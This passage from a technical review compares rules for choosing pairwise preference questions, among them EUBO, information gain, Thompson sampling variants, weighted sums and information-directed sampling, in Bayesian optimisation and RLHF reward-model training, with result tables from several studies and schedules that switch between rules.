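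Like EUBO, double Thompson sampling tends to pair options that could be the best, but it selects an option according to its chance of being best, regardless of how much better it would be. Suppose reply A is certainly worth 1. Reply B is worth 1.01 or 0.97 with equal probability, and reply C is worth 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. If the person makes no mistakes, comparing A with C raises the expected utility of the recommendation from 1 to 1.45, while comparing A with B raises it only to 1.005. EUBO therefore selects A and C, while double Thompson sampling compares A with B about 86% of the time.

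In the tests by Astudillo and colleagues, EUBO generally beat Thompson sampling on small problems with Gaussian processes. The same may not hold for chatbots, because the proof that EUBO picks the best question depends on being able to recommend the option the person has just chosen, and chatbots mostly receive prompts for which nobody has compared replies. The most valuable comparison may be one that improves the reward model's scores for thousands of other prompts, even if both replies being compared are mediocre.

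Favouring promising replies can also waste questions. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that this can happen with existing rules based on optimistic scores. It proposes reducing uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the system. This is closer to what Ellis and colleagues do for robots. The theory covers a simplified problem with a fixed set of replies and no prompts.

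### Larger savings from updating as answers arrive

Part of the same team has since reported a much larger reduction in the number of comparisons needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on up to 200,000 prompts. The simulated person was again a reward model, this time built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a million comparisons to match a billion with ordinary RLHF, a thousandfold reduction.

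Their method differs from ordinary RLHF in when it updates the models as well as in how it chooses questions. Ordinary RLHF collects every comparison from the original system's replies, fits the reward model, and then trains the system. The new method updates both the reward model and the system after every 64 comparisons, so later questions compare the improved system's replies. It also uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which replies to compare.

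Earlier methods that updated continuously improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive constant added to every training signal. The tenfold saving comes from all these changes together, so it overstates what a better acquisition rule would achieve alone.

### When informative questions make poor training data

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared more rules and found that double Thompson sampling did worse than choosing at random. They started from about 60,000 prompts and had a pool of 30 language models write the replies. Each rule picked two replies per prompt, and another language model judged which was better.

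They fitted a reward model to the resulting pairs and scored it on RewardBench 2, a standard test. Separately, they used the pairs to train a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot to favour the preferred reply in each pair without using a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, with the chatbot's scores averaged over four tests.

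| Rule | Replies it pairs | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Infomax | The two whose comparison is most uncertain | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that could each be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The two that could differ most in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |

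Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 for the reward model or 0.008 for the chatbot. By that standard, infomax and random choice tied on the reward model, and double Thompson sampling was clearly worse than both. For the chatbot, infomax and double Thompson sampling were both worse than random choice.

The last two rules, which Melikidze and colleagues designed, pair a good reply with a bad one. The chatbot did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from these rules than with 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older rules. This result is awkward for both EUBO and information gain, because if the learner is already fairly sure which reply is better, the answer provides little information and the bad reply adds almost nothing to EUBO.

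The likely explanation is that DPO trains the chatbot on the two replies themselves, so a pair with a large, reliable difference gives it a clear example to imitate and another to avoid. Two excellent replies give it little contrast, even if knowing which is better would be very informative. Random choice and double Thompson sampling did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other training methods, but only with large datasets.

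This account is less convincing for the reward model, where DeltaUCB also beat infomax. This may be because ordinary training learns less from subtle comparisons than an ideal Bayesian learner would. Or the networks' disagreement may be a poor measure of uncertainty, in which case infomax was not selecting the most informative questions.

The conflict with the 2024 experiment may also be smaller than it looks. In that experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether the reward model could find the best of 100 replies from one language model. RewardBench 2 tests the reward model on replies it did not choose, and the chatbots in the newer study learned directly from the pairs. A rule that concentrates on the best replies could easily do well on the 2024 test and badly on the other two.

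Zhao and Jun recommend almost the reverse of pairing good replies with bad ones. Their goal is to predict the preferred reply in every pair, so their learner concentrates on pairs whose order is still unclear. It computes a confidence interval for each difference in reward. The learner can ignore a pair whose interval lies entirely above zero, because the order is settled even if the interval is wide, but it still needs to narrow any interval that includes zero. A rule based only on width would choose a settled pair with a wide interval over an unsettled pair with a narrower one.

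Their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and simulated data. But under their goal, a mistake about a near tie counts as much as a mistake about a large difference, even though the near-tie mistake would do much less harm to a system trained on the reward model. The goal also assumes that each prompt comes with two fixed replies, so the learner chooses among prompts and can't look for a better reply.

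Choosing questions carefully may matter less as language models improve. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection with DPO against random choice, using the same number of labels for each. The active method first selected prompts on which the system was uncertain, then filtered the pairs by their difference in reward. A strong model's own replies are already varied and relevant to what it will do next, so a selection rule can add less.

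### Questions that a language model helps to ask

Language models can also help a learner ask one person about their tastes. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, did this for news recommendations, using information gain to choose the questions. GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. The learner then represented the person's taste as ten unknown weights.

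Each question compared two imaginary articles with two features each. There were 990 possible questions, few enough for the learner to score them all. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring one into ordinary language and wrote an example of each article. After five minutes of questions, the person chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles, and the learner tried to predict the choices.

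About 40 people tested each version. Questions chosen by information gain led to better predictions than pairwise questions that GPT-4 made up itself, when the same statistical model made the predictions in both cases. Predictions got worse when GPT-4 didn't word the questions and people had to interpret the lists of features themselves. One person reported being "thoroughly confused".

Unlike most work on language models, the study used real people, but it compared information gain only with a language model's judgement, not with random questions or EUBO. It measured success by prediction, which favours information gain. A service that had to recommend one article might have done as well with fewer questions about topics the reader disliked.

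LILO uses EUBO to choose which pairs a language model labels based on a person's comments. Kobalczyk and colleagues allowed 8, 16 or 32 labels per round, and EUBO's advantage over random pairs was largest at the smallest limits. This is expected, because with enough labels even random pairs cover most of what the comments imply.

An appendix also compares EUBO with BALD, in a version without comments or a language model. Simulated people answered two comparisons per round. The table shows the true utility of the best design found so far, rescaled from 0 to 1.

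| Round | EUBO | BALD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.691 |
| 8 | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.828 |
| 12 | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.885 |
| 16 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.919 |

This is the only experiment in this section that compares EUBO with BALD, and the two rules performed almost equally well. The standard errors run from about 0.006 to 0.016, so even the gap in round 8 could easily be due to chance. The method of selecting EUBO's two questions mattered about as much as the choice of rule. The version in the table selects a group of options together and compares pairs within it. A simpler version, which uses the two highest-scoring questions, finished at 0.928, behind BALD.

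The rules also had limited influence on the result because they determined only which of the measured designs the person compared. A separate rule, expected improvement, determined which designs to measure next.

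## Schedules that combine the two rules

Someone who wants both a good recommendation and a reusable model could use both rules in one session. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting with information gain to map the person's preferences and find regions where different vibrations feel the same, then switching to EUBO to refine the recommendation.

### A schedule for 40 questions

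The proposal leaves open when to switch. The simplest choice is a fixed number of questions. For example:

1. For the first 15 questions, the learner asks about the pair with the highest information gain.
2. For the other 25, it asks about the pair with the highest EUBO, skipping pairs that the person probably can't tell apart.

An adaptive version would switch once few plausible peaks remain. After each answer from the tenth onwards, the learner could run this check:

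1. Draw 200 utility functions from its beliefs and find the best option under each.
2. Group together the best options that lie within one lengthscale of each other.
3. Count the groups that contain at least 5% of the draws.
4. Switch to EUBO if at most two groups are left, or after question 25 in any case.

All these numbers are illustrative. The deadline matters because 40 answers give only a coarse map, so the number of groups may never fall to two.

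The second phase also needs an explicit filter, such as skipping any pair for which the learner predicts that the person would pick the better option less than 60% of the time. EUBO ignores σ, so a learner that finds an indistinguishable region and then switches to plain EUBO makes little use of that information.

The two rules give the same first question if every option starts with the same expected utility, because both scores then depend only on v and rise with it. They can differ from the second question on. In the earlier example with s = σ = 1, one win over B raises A's expected utility to 0.46. If C and D are far from everything the person has tried, EUBO is 0.80 for comparing A with C and 0.56 for comparing C with D, so a learner using EUBO compares the winner with a new option. Information gain is 0.37 bits for A and C and 0.41 bits for C and D, so a learner using information gain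 compares the two new options. The length of the first phase therefore determines how long the learner keeps exploring new options before it concentrates on the winners.

### An example where switching beats both rules

Small changes to the earlier example with four kinds of people show what a switch can achieve. Each kind has a special pattern worth 10 to it alone. One plain pattern is worth 1 to kinds 1 and 2, and the other is worth 1 to kinds 3 and 4. Suppose kinds 1 and 3 each make up 40% of people, and kinds 2 and 4 each make up 10%. Everybody dislikes two further patterns, and 70% of each kind find the first one worse. People answer as before, and the learner can ask two questions.

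| Rule | First question | Second question | Average value of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUBO throughout | Special patterns 1 and 3 | The winner against another special pattern | 9 |
| Information gain throughout | The two plain patterns | The two disliked patterns | 8 |
| Information gain, then EUBO | The two plain patterns | The two special patterns still in play | 10 |

The plain patterns split people into two equal halves, so comparing them provides one bit of information. If the person prefers the first plain pattern, they are of kind 1 with probability 80% and of kind 2 otherwise. Comparing special patterns 1 and 2 would show which kind they are, but it provides only 0.72 bits, whereas comparing the disliked patterns provides 0.88. A learner that keeps using information gain therefore compares the disliked patterns, which can't improve the recommendation, while a learner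 that switches to EUBO compares special patterns 1 and 2.

The example depends on having exactly two questions and switching after the first. If the learner switched one question later, it would do no better than if it used information gain throughout.

### When an informative opening should help

A mapping phase is most promising when there are several separated peaks and the early model is unreliable. Several peaks alone don't justify one, because EUBO eventually tests distant regions where the model is uncertain. The risk is that the model wrongly rules out a region, for example because a few early answers led to too long an estimated lengthscale. Information gain is more likely than EUBO to expose that mistake.

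Even so, information gain about f is an indirect remedy for a badly tuned kernel, because it is calculated as if the kernel were correct. Work on ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where the learner measures utility directly, addresses the problem more explicitly. *Pragmatic Curiosity* describes self-correcting Bayesian optimisation, which adds a criterion for improving the model to the search for the best option. Informed initialisation, a related idea from 2025, applies similar reasoning to the opening measurements, which researchers usually spread out evenly or choose at random. Both make it more plausible that improving the model early can help later, but a direct measurement reveals much more than an A-or-B answer, so the same effort may achieve less with comparisons.

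The budget must also be large enough for the second phase to use the information gathered in the first. Among the methods Haltia and colleagues tested, CoExBO can train a preference model on 50 or 100 comparisons before the search begins. This training made later progress faster, but it used a third or two-thirds of a budget of 150, and the faster progress had not made up for those comparisons by the time the budget ran out. CoExBO chooses the comparisons at random, so a first phase with well-chosen comparisons might have made up for them sooner.

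Expected reuse strengthens the case, since the map then has value of its own even if it doesn't improve today's recommendation.

In other situations, a mapping phase is probably a waste:

- With very few questions, there is no time to benefit from the map.
- If utility has one smooth peak, comparisons near the best option so far show which way to move, and a map of distant regions adds little.
- If the learner starts with a good prior, such as one fitted to hundreds of earlier users, it already has a rough map.

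The last point applies only if the prior is right. A confident but wrong prior is one of the better reasons to start with questions chosen for information gain.

### Random openings

Many published tests of EUBO, including those by Astudillo and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, already use a two-phase schedule because they begin with random questions. These questions give the model some data from across the whole range, so they act as a crude form of mapping.

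In Astudillo and colleagues' tests, the opening questions made up only about 10% to 16% of the total. The same formula, four random questions per setting, would use 16 of the 40 questions about vibrations, or 40%, so how the learner chooses the opening questions matters much more there.

The results for EUBO are therefore results for random questions followed by EUBO, and they don't show how well EUBO performs without an opening phase. A fair test of the proposal would keep the second phase fixed and vary only the opening, with random questions in one group, information gain in another, and EUBO from the start in a third. If the first two groups did equally well, the benefit of the opening would come from spreading the questions out, which doesn't require information gain.

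### Adding the scores together

Instead of switching, a learner can give every question a combined score:

Score(A, B) = EUBO(A, B) + w × IG(A, B)

The weight w sets how much utility one bit is worth. In the earlier example with four options, the two good options, A and B, have an EUBO of 2.19 and an information gain of 0.17 bits. The two unfamiliar ones, C and D, have an EUBO of −0.15 and an information gain of 0.56 bits. The combined score is highest for A and B if w is below about 6, and for C and D if w is above that. No other pair scores highest at any w, so in this example the sum always selects the question that one of the two rules would choose on its own.

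The threshold also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all the utilities and σ by ten leaves the person's choices and the information gains unchanged but raises the threshold from 6 to 60. A weight that worked in one study may therefore be useless in another that scales utility differently.

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) proposes a weighted sum that avoids this problem. As Astudillo and colleagues describe it, one option in each question is the one the person chose last time. The other is the option x with the highest value of

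w × log P(x is an improvement) + IG(x, last winner)

A probability has no units of utility, so rescaling f and σ together leaves the score unchanged. However, the first term ignores the size of the improvement, and the user must still choose w. The logarithm also heavily penalises options that are unlikely to be an improvement. For example, with w = 1, natural logarithms and information measured in bits, the information term can add at most 1, so the learner will never choose an option whose chance of being an improvement is less than 37% of the chance for the most promising challenger.

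Fixing one option also limits which questions the information term can choose. In the four-option example, if the last winner was A, the learner can't compare C with D. The rule therefore explores by testing new options against a good one, much as EUBO does, and would be a poor way to learn preferences across all the options.

A follow-up, *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), used this rule to compare three ways of computing the learner's beliefs, repeating each experiment 20 times. Because the experiments compared these methods, they don't show how much the information term contributed.

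### Information-directed sampling

Information-directed sampling divides instead of adding, so it needs no weight. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy developed it for problems in which every choice counts, such as deciding which advertisement to show. In its simplest form, the learner takes the action with the lowest value of

(expected regret)² / information gain

An action can score well by giving up little utility or by providing a lot of information. Multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies every ratio by 100, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

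One way to adapt this to pairs is to define a question's regret as the expected utility of the truly best option minus the question's EUBO. In the four-option example, the truly best option has an expected utility of about 2.22, so the regret is about 0.02 for comparing A with B and 2.37 for comparing C with D. The ratios are about 0.003 and 10. Even if the answer about C and D provided a full bit, its ratio would be 5.6, so the learner would still ask about A and B.

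This is sensible if the person has to experience the options. Walking in a bad exoskeleton gait is unpleasant, so a learner should request it only with good reason. But if only the final recommendation matters, comparing two poor options is no worse for the person than comparing two good ones, and the ratio penalises it unnecessarily.

### Changing the weight as the learner becomes more certain

Li and colleagues adjust the weight on information automatically. Their method has three steps:

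1. For each action that would provide some information, the learner divides the expected regret by the information gain. It takes a high value from this list (the 75th percentile in most of their tests) as the going rate for a bit.
2. It multiplies that rate by the share of its initial uncertainty that remains, and by a constant k.
3. It uses the result as the weight, within set limits.

The first step resolves the difference in units between information gain and EUBO. The second reduces the weight on information gain as the learner becomes more certain, so the switch to EUBO is gradual.

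Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems in which a learner places a sensor eight times and then makes a decision. In the first, the learner looks for the source of a leak so that it can send a response team. In the second, errors near important sites cost more. In the third, the learner decides which two of six suspected leaks to repair. The table shows the expected loss from the decision, averaged over the eight measurements and 20 runs, so lower is better. The first two columns are multiplied by 1,000.

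| Rule | Find the source | Protect important sites | Choose repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement in the decision | 11.8 | 35.7 | 15.6 |
| Information gain | 13.3 | 43.2 | 24.5 |
| Weighted sum, fixed weight of 5 | 13.3 | 43.2 | 14.9 |
| Weighted sum, adaptive weight | 7.2 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Information-directed sampling | 12.0 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| Random | 24.5 | 52.2 | 35.0 |

The adaptive weight clearly helped on the source-finding problem. Li and colleagues had given the learner a prior that put most of the probability in the wrong region, so starting with informative questions should help there. On the other two problems, the adaptive sum and the purely decision-based rule performed too similarly to tell apart.

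A fixed weight is sensitive to units. On the first two problems, the losses were so small that a weight of 5 made the sum behave like pure information gain. Of the five fixed weights Li and colleagues tried, the best was 0.1 on the first problem, 0 on the second and 5 on the third. The adaptive version was easier to tune, with 12 of 27 settings coming within 5% of the best adaptive result for the problem, compared with 3 of 15 for fixed weights. But it still needed some tuning, since they set k to 4 for the repair problem and 1 for the others.

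These experiments most closely match the choice between EUBO and information gain, because the first rule measures the value of information for a decision. But the sensors returned numerical readings rather than preferences, and eight measurements are far fewer than 40 questions.

### Pragmatic Curiosity with preferences

Li and colleagues also tested weighted sums on preference problems. In each round, the learner chose two designs and ran both through a simulator, and a simulated person then said which outcomes they preferred, without making mistakes. The score for a pair had three parts:

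- The goal term, which is high if at least one design looks good.
- Information about how designs produce outcomes.
- Information about the person's preferences.

These tests used a fixed weight of 1 or 0 for each part instead of the adaptive weight. The table shows the true utility of the best design found, averaged over 20 runs. Higher is better, and the first two columns are in thousands.

| Parts of the score | Vehicle safety | Penicillin production | Energy allocation |
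|---|---|---|---|
| None (random designs) | −27.8 | −335.0 | −1.247 |
| Both kinds of information | −27.7 | −336.5 | −1.826 |
| Goal only | −25.7 | −337.2 | −1.953 |
| Goal and information about preferences | −25.8 | −336.4 | 5.919 |
| All three | −25.7 | −332.0 | 5.859 |

In vehicle safety, the goal term alone did as well as any alternative. In penicillin production, the full score did best, but its lead over random designs was smaller than its standard error. But in energy allocation, where the learner places equipment on an electricity network and trades off cost against reliability and fairness, adding information about preferences to the goal term raised the final utility from −1.953 to 5.919.

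The goal term here differs from EUBO, so its benefit from an information term doesn't show that EUBO would benefit as much. The goal term is the higher of the two expected utilities, whereas EUBO is the expected value of the higher utility. If the learner knows what outcomes each design produces, then in the four-option example the goal term is 2.0 whether A is paired with B, C, D or a copy of itself. EUBO scores A and B above A and C, but the goal term doesn't distinguish between A's partners, which may explain why it did worse than random designs in energy allocation when used alone. The information term adds an incentive to explore that EUBO already has in part.

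A second experiment on energy allocation did include EUBO. Li and colleagues compared their full score with four methods based on Lin and colleagues' work. Some of these methods use noisy expected improvement, a version of expected improvement that allows for uncertainty about earlier results.

| Method | Best design at the end | Average over the session |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 7.0 | 6.25 |
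| EUBO throughout | 6.9 | 6.63 |
| EUBO, then noisy expected improvement | 6.3 | 6.04 |
| Noisy expected improvement, then EUBO | 6.0 | 5.54 |
| Noisy expected improvement, with occasional EUBO questions | 5.8 | 5.60 |
| Random | 5.1 | 4.60 |

EUBO improved faster early on and had the highest average over the session, but the combined score had the highest final mean. The final difference of 0.1 is no larger than EUBO's standard error, so the two were effectively tied at the end. These scores are not comparable with those in the previous table, where random designs reached only −1.247 on a problem with the same name.

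Both methods that switched did worse than using EUBO throughout, but this is not evidence against the proposal for vibrations, because neither method had a phase devoted to information gain. They switched between EUBO and another rule for finding good designs. They also froze the learner's model of the outcomes at the switch, which may have hurt them regardless of the order. A fairer test would keep updating the model and change only the acquisition rule.

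### Switching without a schedule

A learner that can compare the value of different actions may not need a planned switch. Haltia and colleagues' learner, for example, chooses between comparisons and direct measurements by their expected gain per unit of cost. On a test function with six settings, where a measurement cost five times as much as a comparison, comparisons took up 95% of the spending in the first quarter of the budget and 4% in the last. When Haltia and colleagues made the comparisons ten times as noisy, the share in the first quarter fell to 31%, an adjustment that a fixed schedule could not have made.

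The same approach won't produce a mapping phase like the one Zhang and colleagues propose. The learner switches between two sources of data and scores both by their immediate effect on the recommendation, so a broad question that helps only ten answers later scores close to zero. An explicit bonus for information could make such a question worth asking, but it would bring back the problem of choosing a weight.

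### Asking everything at the start

When questions alternate with slow experiments, the learner also has to decide when to ask. Lin and colleagues compared their three rounds of 25 questions with asking all 75 after the first batch of experiments. Asking everything early lets every later batch benefit from all the answers, but the learner then has to choose its questions knowing less about which outcomes are achievable.

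The main text of their paper reports no statistically significant difference between the two timings for any method that uses a separate preference model, but a figure caption says that active learning methods, the group that includes BALD, benefit most from asking everything at the start. The supplement helps to explain this apparent conflict, because it links the larger gains to methods that search the wide box of possible outcomes. The caption seems to describe which timing did better on average, while the main text says that 30 runs were too few to distinguish the differences from chance.

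Lin and colleagues point out that this pattern makes sense because the box stays the same however many experiments the learner has run. Waiting therefore does not improve the search region, and asking early only helps. Waiting is more useful for EUBO over plausible outcomes, since each batch of experiments gives a more precise estimate of what is achievable. For EUBO, the benefits of asking early and of waiting roughly cancelled. Spreading the questions out was only marginally better, so a busy person could answer them all in one sitting and lose little.

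By contrast, a method that could compare only designs it had already measured did much better with questions spread over the session, because at the start it could ask only about the first random designs.

The learner could also combine the rules by asking broad questions at the start, when little is known about what is achievable, and switching to EUBO questions once experiments have narrowed the range. Lin and colleagues didn't test this order, because each of their learners used the same question rule throughout.
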